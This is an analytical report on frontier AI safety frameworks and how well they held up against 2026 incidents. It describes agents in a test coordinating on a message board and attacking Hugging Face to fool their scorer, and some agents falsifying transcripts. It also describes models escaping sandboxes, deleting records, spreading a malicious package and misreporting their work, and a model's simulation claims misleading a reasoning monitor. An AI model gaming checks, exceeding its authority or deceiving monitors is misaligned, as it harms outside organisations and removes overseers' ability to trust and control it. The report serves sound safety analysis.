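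A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out which safeguards would be enough at that level, so if a model reached it, OpenAI was to halt further development until it had worked them out.

### Persuasion leaves the list and comes back

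An earlier version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion. The company removed persuasion in April 2025, saying that it did not fit the criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that OpenAI would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of influence operations.

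The decision follows largely from how OpenAI measures severity. A manipulated election might kill nobody directly, and its cost in dollars would be very hard to estimate. Propaganda is also much older than AI, and its effects usually build up slowly. The decision was reasonable by these criteria, but a company that counted damage to democratic institutions as severe harm could easily have decided otherwise.

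A year later, OpenAI included persuasion again, as "harmful manipulation", in its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026. The framework describes how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, and also covers cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Its definition of severe harm includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in property damage or loss, a far lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's.

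OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and gives no capability tiers for it, though it sets out three for each of the other risks. It thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That may be true, because an influence campaign depends heavily on who runs it and how many people it reaches. Still, the law put manipulation back on a list without producing much standing mitigation.

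### What OpenAI changed in 2026

In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but it probably did not do so in time. In August 2026 it said that preliminary tests of Astra, an upcoming model, could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI then promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to revise the framework. Many of Astra's workloads stayed paused until they met stricter security requirements, while some training that already met them continued. No new version of the framework seems to have appeared by early December.

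OpenAI has since changed its practice, and its models now train without live internet access. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release.

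These measures depend much less on the list. Isolation and monitoring should help whether a model is looking for software flaws or doing something nobody thought of, just as portable pumps help a nuclear plant regardless of what cut its power. Isolation and monitoring are also expensive. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model increases the computing needed to run it by about 20 percent.

### Anthropic before and after February 2026

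Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. Until early 2026, the framework defined capability thresholds and the safeguards each would require, which the company called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes this as a public commitment not to train or deploy a model that could cause catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If the safeguards were late, the company would have to pause.

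Version 3, from February 2026, removed that implied promise. The July update of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two columns beside each threshold. One lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors, and the other lists what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Anthropic's plans for itself can differ widely from what it recommends for the industry. One threshold covers models that could replace the scarce experts needed to design a new biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as its current ones to more uses of its models, and to advise policymakers on the most worrying routes to such a weapon. It recommends that the industry make a strong argument that even a well-funded team could not get much help from the model, including by stealing it. That would probably require security good enough to resist state-backed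 hackers, which Anthropic does not promise to have.

Two new documents are meant to make up for some of this. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public, non-binding goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records one such goal, which was to build an internal method for finding "jailbreaks" (ways around a model's safeguards) by 1 January 2027. The method had to be at least as good as the combined efforts of outsiders in the company's reward programme. Anthropic finished it in October 2026. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from Anthropic's models, including some used only internally.

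The reports are a form of continuing review, though they still rely on listed threats. In the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the section on misalignment (AI systems with harmful aims of their own) rests on eight main claims. One of these, that the threat modelling is sufficient, takes up about two of the section's more than sixty pages.

### Anthropic's reasons, and GovAI's doubts

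Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective action problem. If it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. OpenAI also allows itself to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided it says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival.

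*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, explains the second reason, which is that a company has an incentive not to admit reaching a threshold if doing so triggers a very burdensome duty. Anthropic also says it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests and safeguards more advanced systems will need.

Williams and Freund worry most about the loss of the pause, which would have been a costly and therefore credible warning. A report that finds the risk unacceptable but justifies going ahead would attract much less attention. They also fear that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding any new reporting. They argue that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should press harder for regulation. It could also have promised more on its own, such as minimum spending on its safety goals. Anthropic still chooses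 its own goals and grades its own progress.

They became more positive as they studied the policy. They had never thought a pause very likely, and the old policy had an escape clause. They prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would break under pressure. Anthropic kept its existing protections and said it would try to match a competitor's better ones if the cost was similar. The reports on internal models add something no other company offered in a structured way.

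This assessment is fair, though perhaps too dismissive of the pause. Even if a company would probably break a promise, having made it gives the company more to lose by doing so, which is part of Kydland and Prescott's case for commitment.

Anthropic would consider its threshold for AI research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation plausibly explained much of a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Doubling means that two years of progress happen in one. If a model's effective scale normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold at the doubled pace.

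In August 2026 Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of two. The evaluation organisation METR, which saw a private version of the Risk Report, judged it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that models in July had already crossed the threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards "not crossed". Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

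On 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met in a filing for its planned sale of shares. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. Once the threshold is met, the policy calls for ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development, systematic checks of the models' behaviour, and published reports with outside review, but it does not require the company to stop.

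This gives some support to the argument about honesty, because Anthropic declared a threshold early, based on a forecast, once declaring it had become less burdensome. But AI research may simply have sped up in the autumn. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right, since Anthropic has not published the forecasts.

Version 3 also changed the list. Anthropic added the risk that a trusted AI system could sabotage important work, such as the training of its successors. It divided chemical and biological weapons into known and new kinds. It removed nuclear and radiological weapons, as well as references to cyber operations, which it had been assessing without making them a formal category. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic did not explain the removals, and suggest that it may have come to see these risks as unlikely to cause a true catastrophe. Leaving out cybersecurity is odd,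 because it was the first category in which OpenAI could not rule out that a model had reached its highest threshold.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* covers weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation, and describes a more exploratory approach to models that might resist human control. The company regularly tests its models, aiming to detect when one is approaching a level. When a model reaches a level, the company prepares a safety case for internal review before release, and in some cases before large-scale internal use.

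Google DeepMind added manipulation to its list of risks five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own. The two companies had much the same evidence about what AI could do, so they probably disagreed about what belongs on such a list.

### The European Union's four risks and open search

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

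The Code combines a list with a search. Every signatory to its safety chapter must assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others, in roughly this way:

1. It compiles a list of risks that the model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It has to consider research, incidents and what it knows about the model and similar ones.
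2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk.
3. It decides which of them are "systemic", meaning broadly that they arise from the abilities of the most advanced models and could do harm on a large scale.
4. It writes scenarios for every systemic risk it has identified, including the four specified ones, and uses them in its later analysis.

When a company finds a hazard in this way, it develops scenarios for it and assesses it without waiting for the Code to be amended. Among the rules for AI, this comes closest to FERC's requirement that dam consultants look for unlisted failures. But FERC requires the consultants to be independent, while the Code leaves most of the search to the developer.

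The search for risks may add little to the Code's list. OpenAI describes a broad process that draws on its own research, academics, industry bodies and governments, yet it identifies only the four risks that the Code already specifies. Those may well be the right four, but identifying only them is weak evidence that OpenAI searched widely. OpenAI also leaves its entry for manipulation blank, which seems to fall short of the measurable tiers that the Code asks for on each specified risk.

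In March 2025, members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act objected to a draft of the Code that made assessing some risks voluntary, including risks to fundamental rights and democracy. They called this dangerous and undemocratic, and argued that a code of practice could not narrow a law that legislators had already agreed. The Act's text supports them well, since its definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights. However, the Act deals with much discrimination elsewhere, through rules on particular uses of AI such as hiring.

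The final version partly reversed this change. Developers must consider risks to rights when they compile their lists, but none of the specified risks covers discrimination or privacy. A company that considers such a risk and decides it is not systemic therefore has no further obligations under this part of the Code.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, works differently. It defines catastrophic risk and requires large developers to publish a framework for managing it, but leaves them to choose the thresholds and safeguards. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a definition of its own:

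| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as first passed |
|---|---|---|
| **Term** | Catastrophic risk | Critical harm |
| **Deaths or serious injuries** | More than 50 | 100 or more |
| **Damage** | More than $1 billion, in a single incident | At least $1 billion |
| **Weapons** | Expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Creation or use of such a weapon |
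| **The model's own conduct** | A cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight | What would be a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence, without meaningful human intervention |
| **Loss of control** | Evading the control of its developer or user | No separate entry |

The governor signed the New York bill in December 2025, after agreeing on amendments with the legislature that brought it largely into line with California's law, including its lower casualty threshold. Companies therefore face roughly one American definition instead of two, which makes compliance easier. However, any gap in California's definition now also exists in New York's.

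California's definition covers a cyberattack only if a model carries it out without meaningful oversight. If a criminal closely directed a model to shut down a power grid, the attack would apparently fall outside the definition, although the damage would be the same. OpenAI's High threshold has no such limit. California's definition also requires a "single incident", which excludes a thousand small frauds that add up to a billion dollars.

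SB 53 requires companies to report certain safety incidents and to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. It also requires them to follow whatever framework they publish, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But OpenAI and Anthropic each now keep a separate document for legal compliance, so this duty probably applies to that document. Their own policies, which contain most of the detail about the worst risks, remain much easier to change.

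The same danger can thus have a very different status from one list to the next:

| | OpenAI's own list | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Biological and chemical weapons** | Tracked | Two thresholds | Threshold | Specified | Listed |
| **Nuclear and radiological weapons** | Research only | Removed | Threshold | Specified | Listed |
| **Cyberattacks** | Tracked | No threshold | Threshold | Specified | Listed if without human oversight |
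| **Faster AI research** | Tracked | Threshold | Threshold | A source of other risks | Not listed |
| **Loss of control or sabotage** | Mostly research only | Threshold | Exploratory | Specified | Listed |
| **Manipulation** | Removed | No threshold | Threshold | Specified | Not listed |

Biological and chemical weapons are the only danger that all five give a full entry. They differ most on manipulation, and that disagreement would be hard to settle with better tests because it is about whether damage to public debate counts as a catastrophe.

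### Scoring the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who is responsible. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent.

A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 52 percent. The leading company could therefore improve a great deal by adopting its rivals' practices, but the remaining 48 percent is for things that no company had written down in full.

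Almost none of the companies stated in numbers how much risk they would accept, specified capability thresholds at which they would pause development, or had a systematic way to find unknown risks. One such method is open-ended red teaming, in which testers attack or explore a model without a list of what they expect to find. Mylius had also noticed this lack of a systematic method. These companies therefore have fairly detailed duties for the hazards they have named, but little more than a general intention to deal with others.

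The percentages depend on the researchers' choice of criteria and weights, and a young industry was always likely to score badly against standards that nuclear power took decades to develop. The scores also predate the changes of 2026. Anthropic would probably now lose marks for dropping its pause and gain some for its Risk Reports. The gap on unknown risks is the most solid finding, because readers can check it by looking for a described procedure.

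### Policies and conduct

This kind of score measures what a company has written. A company might search very well for new hazards without mentioning it, or describe a search that nobody carries out.

For example, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nobody was monitoring the model that broke into another company's systems in July 2026, because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. A reader of the framework could not have known that the model was unmonitored. It is also hard to learn who does the work. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team the month before, but OpenAI says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

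Anthropic (2026) discloses its own lapses in a public history of its policy, which includes a review of the first year. One set of tests was three days late, some left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and one was not designed to provide the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of this had posed more than minimal risk, which is plausible for the three-day delay. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, so that staff would not have to rush.

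The history also shows that Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy in less than three years, five of them in 2026. In May 2025, eight days before it first applied its next level of security to a model, the company narrowed the range of insiders that level had to protect against. The change may have sensibly corrected an unrealistic standard, but someone who checked only whether the company met its current policy would have missed that the policy had just become easier to meet.

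A developer can also do more than its policy requires. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its latest model had not crossed the threshold for automating research, so its policy did not require a formal case about the risk of misalignment. The company admitted that ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold was becoming harder and more subjective, and published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway.

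## AI incidents of 2026 as a test of the lists

In 2026, AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during safety tests. OpenAI also slowed work on one model and shelved another over safety concerns. These cases allow a rough comparison between the risks the companies had listed in advance and what happened.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran them as agents, which take long series of actions without human direction, and intended each one to work alone in a sandbox with no internet access. But METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models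 and data. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

Some of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents rarely gave up. Most had already got the right answer by cheating, but they wrongly assumed that the scorer would check their method. Since it did not, the attack could not have improved their scores.

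OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had covered part of what happened. Cybersecurity was a tracked category, OpenAI had already rated one of the two models involved as "High", and the entry for that level mentions models that could get past sandboxing or monitoring. The framework did not describe hundreds of agents with different tasks working together during a test. Two scenarios in its research categories are fairly close, a model that carries out a whole attack undirected and a model that colludes with its AI overseers, but neither involves a large group of agents. One of the outside investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack had also surprised them.

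The missing scenario probably mattered less than where the safeguards applied. The framework required protection against a model's own misbehaviour before "large-scale internal deployment", and it is unclear whether a test with tens of thousands of agents counts. OpenAI ran these tests without the protections it gives its customers' models and without its chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Such a monitor can detect an agent attacking another company even if nobody has foreseen 700 agents doing so together.

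OpenAI had a good reason to leave out some of the protections. A filter that blocks hacking would ruin a test of hacking ability, which OpenAI needs to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. Testing for a danger on the list therefore helped create the hazard, much as the worker at Browns Ferry started a fire while checking for air leaks. But the need for a valid test does not explain the lack of monitoring, which OpenAI could have done without spoiling the results.

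OpenAI reports that the monitoring in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. The records that monitors rely on may also not be fully reliable. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, while OpenAI states in its technical report that no attempt it observed had changed the logs its monitors use.

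### Two months of warnings

The technical report calls the incident a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". That may be true of the whole attack, but several of its parts had already appeared:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note asking other agents for a file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
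| 27 June | Responders to a security alert trace it to a hacking test and the message board, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents overload a shared service, and security staff find that they have taken control of it |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume after repairs, which also wipe the board |
| 8 July | Agents rebuild the board |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
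| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to discover agents inside its own research systems |

The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or understand why it mattered, although other staff had seen it weeks earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The closest parallel in the disaster inquiries is a warning that never led to a decision. A longer list of scenarios might have helped the on-call staff recognise what they were looking at, but a rule about when to stop a test would have helped more.

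OpenAI has since written such a rule. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company now requires monitoring for all tests and reinforcement learning in which the model can use tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the weaker of the two models in the attack.

The new arrangements were tested on 20 September, when a model in training got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half more hours. Detection had improved a great deal since July, but the response was still slow. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, adds that OpenAI halted training of its most capable models for 11 days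 and now has a control that can stop a research workload within 35 seconds.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems, and the company found a fourth in August. All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

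In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and then gained access to a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target and deleted some records. An internal research model stopped once it identified its target as real. This may have been luck, because it usually continued when researchers reran it from earlier points in the same episode. The fourth incident, in January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic has studied that incident less closely.

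The thresholds in Anthropic's policy don't really fit these events, because none of them covered cyberattacks. The policy did list sabotage by a trusted AI system, but Anthropic found no hidden goals or attempts to evade oversight in the models, which were recklessly pursuing the task they had been set.

Continuing review had done somewhat better. Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, had described milder forms of this recklessness, as well as biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. But the company's pre-release checks gave no warning of anything this serious. The company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted limits.

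The main safeguard, the configuration of the test environment, failed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on this single layer. From April the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, but that effort overlooked tests, especially those that outsiders run. Both companies thus left a gap in the same place, and neither company's list of dangerous abilities would have drawn attention to it.

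Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it studied in depth. Its new live monitors reliably catch this behaviour, and the cyber filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three incidents. But new monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation and the monitor accepted this. This is a reason to be cautious about OpenAI's more optimistic result, since the agents at Hugging Face were unusually open about what they were doing.

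Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that the sandbox is closed, that every task has a solution, and that a monitor can end the run. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions ("you should not access the internet") rather than as claims that might turn out to be false. This is a kind of promotion, though the new duties are in operating rules rather than a capability threshold.

The models themselves have improved less. In a simulation based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well these figures predict behaviour on real systems, but 30 percent is high enough that the sandbox clearly still matters.

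### The Critical threshold and Astra

Astra, the model that OpenAI thought might have reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's 7 August announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), gives the text from the Preparedness Framework that provided a clear basis for pausing some of the work on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as required by the framework.

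The threshold's share of the slowdown is harder to determine. OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest training run until 28 August. It has linked the pause to the Hugging Face incident, so it might well have paused without any threshold. The threshold's clearest effect was an extra requirement to monitor Astra whenever it used tools, even outside training and tests. OpenAI dates that requirement to its decision of 7 August.

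OpenAI let work continue where it met stricter security requirements, instead of ordering the halt that its framework prescribes at the Critical level. This is defensible because the company had at that point only failed to rule out that level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level, but also judged the safeguards good enough for release, so the confirmed finding never led to a full halt. OpenAI measured the danger, chose the safeguards and approved its own work in 25 days.

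Tests of the finished model gave mixed results. OpenAI built a simulated version of the hardest Hugging Face tasks, with forbidden targets as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after them in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. But Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than two older models to carry out simulated, unauthorised software supply-chain attacks. Both results can be right, because OpenAI designed its test around the previous incident, and passing it is weaker evidence about a different kind of attack.

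### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it had dropped the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a Reuters story carried by CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went ahead without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

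Neither OpenAI nor the news reports tied the decision to a capability threshold. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on telling users what it had done, according to The Standard's *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns*. The Preparedness Framework could have supplied a criterion, because it accepts consistent instruction-following as one argument that a possibly misaligned model is safe. OpenAI may have been applying some version of this criterion, but the reports give no score the model had to reach.

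So the costliest product decision of the four cases seems to have come from a general review of the model's behaviour. This supports ongoing review, at least when it happens just before a release and the reviewers can block that release. But outsiders cannot check whether a later model has met the same standard or a lower one.

Commercial considerations may also have made the decision easier, because customers have little use for an agent that misreports its work. But they do want one that keeps going when a task gets difficult, as the July agents did to an extreme. In Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Jain describes a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness".

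### How much weight the cases can bear

| Case | Did the framework name it? | Safeguard in place | Result | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Cyber ability, yes; mass coordination in a test, no | Sandbox, without reasoning monitors | Failed | Monitoring of tests and training |
| Anthropic's four incidents | No matching threshold | Configuration of the test environment | Failed | Live blocking and rules for outside testers |
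| Astra | Yes, at the Critical level | Extra security during development | Partial pause, then approval for release | Monitoring of all tool use |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | No threshold cited | Alignment tests before release | OpenAI dropped the release | Focus on the safety of later models |

The safeguards worked better on decisions about new models than on the tests that informed those decisions. This makes sense because the frameworks concentrate on development and release. However, the evidence covers only two companies over a few months.

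Most of the evidence also comes from the developers. METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They acknowledge that worries about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their judgement calls, but they stand by their conclusions. They did not investigate the incidents during training in May, so the account of those early warnings is OpenAI's own.

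Even honest accounts of an incident can change. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models had written that they thought they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that this reasoning was biased and that the models were misaligned. It has since given METR wide access for an independent investigation.

Nobody knows how complete the record is. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that OpenAI revealed six more incidents on 16 September, one of them from October 2025, and that the industry has no common standard for disclosure. The Decoder notes that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

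Successes are even harder to count, since developers seldom report publicly on a sandbox that holds. Anthropic's first search allows a very rough estimate. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents involving six runs, or about 1 run in 23,500. Many of the other runs may have had no real chance to do harm, so the rate among those that did could be much higher. Even at 1 in 23,500, a developer that ran 50,000 such tests should expect about two break-ins.

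## Where comparisons with frontier AI hold and where they fail

Roughly two in every 50,000 of Anthropic's hacking tests led to break-ins. Aviation regulators would not certify a system that failed dangerously on that share of flights. Safety engineers in older industries have methods for reaching far lower failure rates, and several groups of researchers want AI developers to adopt those methods.

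### The case for borrowing

The broadest comparison comes from Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI. All five of the sectors they reviewed mix fixed requirements with estimates of likelihood, but the balance varies a great deal:

| Sector | Fixed requirement | Use of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Withstand a set list of accidents | Estimates for thousands of accident sequences |
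| Aviation | Climb safely after an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off | Ratings of likelihood and severity for many hazards |
| Cybersecurity | Severity scores for known flaws, largely ignoring the chance of an attack | Simulations of yearly losses, mainly for insurers |
| Finance | Pass a stress test | Routine estimates of how much a bank could lose |
| US Navy submarines | Verifiable evidence that the hull will stay watertight | Mainly for new technology |

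Aviation's history is better evidence for this mixture than the table. The industry relied mostly on fixed rules until the late 1990s, then added probabilistic methods, partly because the rules did not prevent accidents caused by interactions between people, procedures and machines. Cybersecurity fits the pattern loosely, since a severity score helps a company decide which flaw to fix first but does not guarantee security.

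Touzet and colleagues propose a similar mixture for AI. In one version, developers would build detailed scenarios and estimate the likelihood and harm of each. Independent experts would audit the work, and a regulator would compare the estimates with a preset limit before allowing release. Touzet and colleagues argue that the probability of the very worst outcomes must be zero and that developers should have to prove it. The older industries do not meet that standard. For example, a nuclear plant that passes its pipe-break test can still melt down in an accident the test did not cover.

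Ziosi and colleagues, a group led from Oxford, searched the AI literature for unsolved problems at each stage of a standard risk-management process, from setting its scope to reducing the risks, and listed 39. They attribute nearly half to a mismatch between frontier AI and established methods, and about a third to poor implementation of measures experts already agree on. The rest mostly reflect a lack of scientific consensus. They conclude that neither existing standards nor current AI safety practices are enough on their own, and they deliberately offer no solutions. They also point out that a topic may have few listed problems because few people have studied it, so the counts are only a rough guide.

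Critics of drawing lessons for AI from older technologies object that AI has a huge range of uses, is hard to detect, and develops quickly and unpredictably. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz replies that an analogy can help even when the technologies differ, because it is useful to learn why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is a good defence of the research, but a regulator who wants to copy a particular rule still has to know which features of the older technology the rule depends on.

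### One in a billion

Aviation has the best-known numerical standard. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), covers failures that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Such a failure must not result from any single fault, and its average probability must be on the order of 1 in a billion per flight hour or lower. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) converts this to one catastrophe in 114,155 years of continuous flight.

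The limit for each failure partly depends on a guess about how many possible failures there are. *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, an older European guidance document, explains that regulators wanted the chance of a serious accident from all such failures together to be at most 1 in 10 million per hour. Nobody could check the total without analysing every system on the aircraft, so they assumed "arbitrarily" that there were about 100 possible failures and gave each an equal share of the limit. An aircraft with 200 could meet the limit for each one and still have twice the intended total risk.

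Manufacturers cannot demonstrate a rate as low as one failure in a billion hours by flying, because they would need about 3 billion hours without a failure to be 95 percent confident. Instead they combine the failure records of separate parts. Suppose two computers do the same job and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion, a tenth of the limit. But if 1 percent of failures have a cause that disables both computers, such as an error in shared software, the chance is about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the limit.

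The FAA does not accept the arithmetic on its own. It applies the numbers only to "statistically controllable" causes of failure, and a design that meets them can still be unacceptable if experience indicates that the failure can happen. Some complex systems are impossible to test exhaustively, so for those the FAA accepts "development assurance", a process in which engineers write down every requirement and verify that the design meets it.

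AI developers can't simply cite that concession, because they don't write a model's behaviour line by line and so can't trace each requirement to a part of the design. Aviation has had difficulty even with much simpler AI. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) found no broadly accepted way to determine the failure rates of machine-learning components, or to show that developers had built them carefully enough.

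It is unclear what unit should replace the flight hour for a general-purpose model. If a model answered a billion requests a day and one answer in a billion gave decisive help to someone planning a mass killing, this would happen about once a day. Aviation's number would therefore be far too lenient if regulators applied it to each request. The developer could collect 3 billion requests in three days, but only after releasing the model, and it would have to recognise every dangerous answer. Future requests would also have to resemble past ones, which they would not if attackers discovered a weakness and used it as often as they could.

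### Predicting behaviour from the design

The nuclear pipe-break test works because engineers can use physical laws to calculate how water, steam and hot metal will behave. Developers have no comparable theory of a frontier model. They train it on data instead of assembling parts whose functions they chose, so they cannot calculate how it will behave in an unfamiliar situation.

Touzet and colleagues conclude that a fixed list of design accidents is unworkable for advanced AI. They argue that models can behave in too many ways to list completely, that they can get around safety rules, and that nobody can directly test for some catastrophes, such as a loss of control.

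Incompleteness alone is not a reason to reject a list of scenarios for AI, since no industry has a complete list and nuclear regulators have found incomplete ones useful for decades. It is much harder to show that a model would behave safely in an event on the list. But engineers can often show that the equipment around the model would. If a computer has no network connection, a model running on it cannot reach the internet, however capable it is. A regulator could require developers to show that a test environment stays closed even if someone misconfigures any one part of it. This requirement would closely resemble the nuclear single-failure rule. It would target the kind of error that let Anthropic's models out, and developers could meet it without a theory of how the models work.

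### Records of failure

Probabilistic analysis needs records of how often parts fail. Ziosi and colleagues find that many AI safeguards are too new to have a track record in real use. Public databases of AI incidents rely heavily on voluntary reports, which favour events that attract publicity over those that are most common or most harmful.

New reactor designs also lack an operating history, as the NRC's advisers have pointed out, but their designers can still use known physics and tests of materials, and can build in a margin for what they do not know. The submarine programme is perhaps a better precedent. It does not certify vessels using estimated probabilities, because nobody can verify them, but they can still help improve a design. Touzet and colleagues describe engineers who used such estimates to study fires in lithium-ion batteries, a new technology on submarines, and to inform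 changes to the design.

Expert judgement can fill some of the gap for AI. Campos and colleagues suggest asking specialists which cybersecurity tasks a model would have to complete before it added 10 percentage points to a criminal group's chance of getting malicious software into a large company. Those tasks would become a test. If a model passed, its developer would need safeguards strong enough to bring the risk back below an agreed limit.

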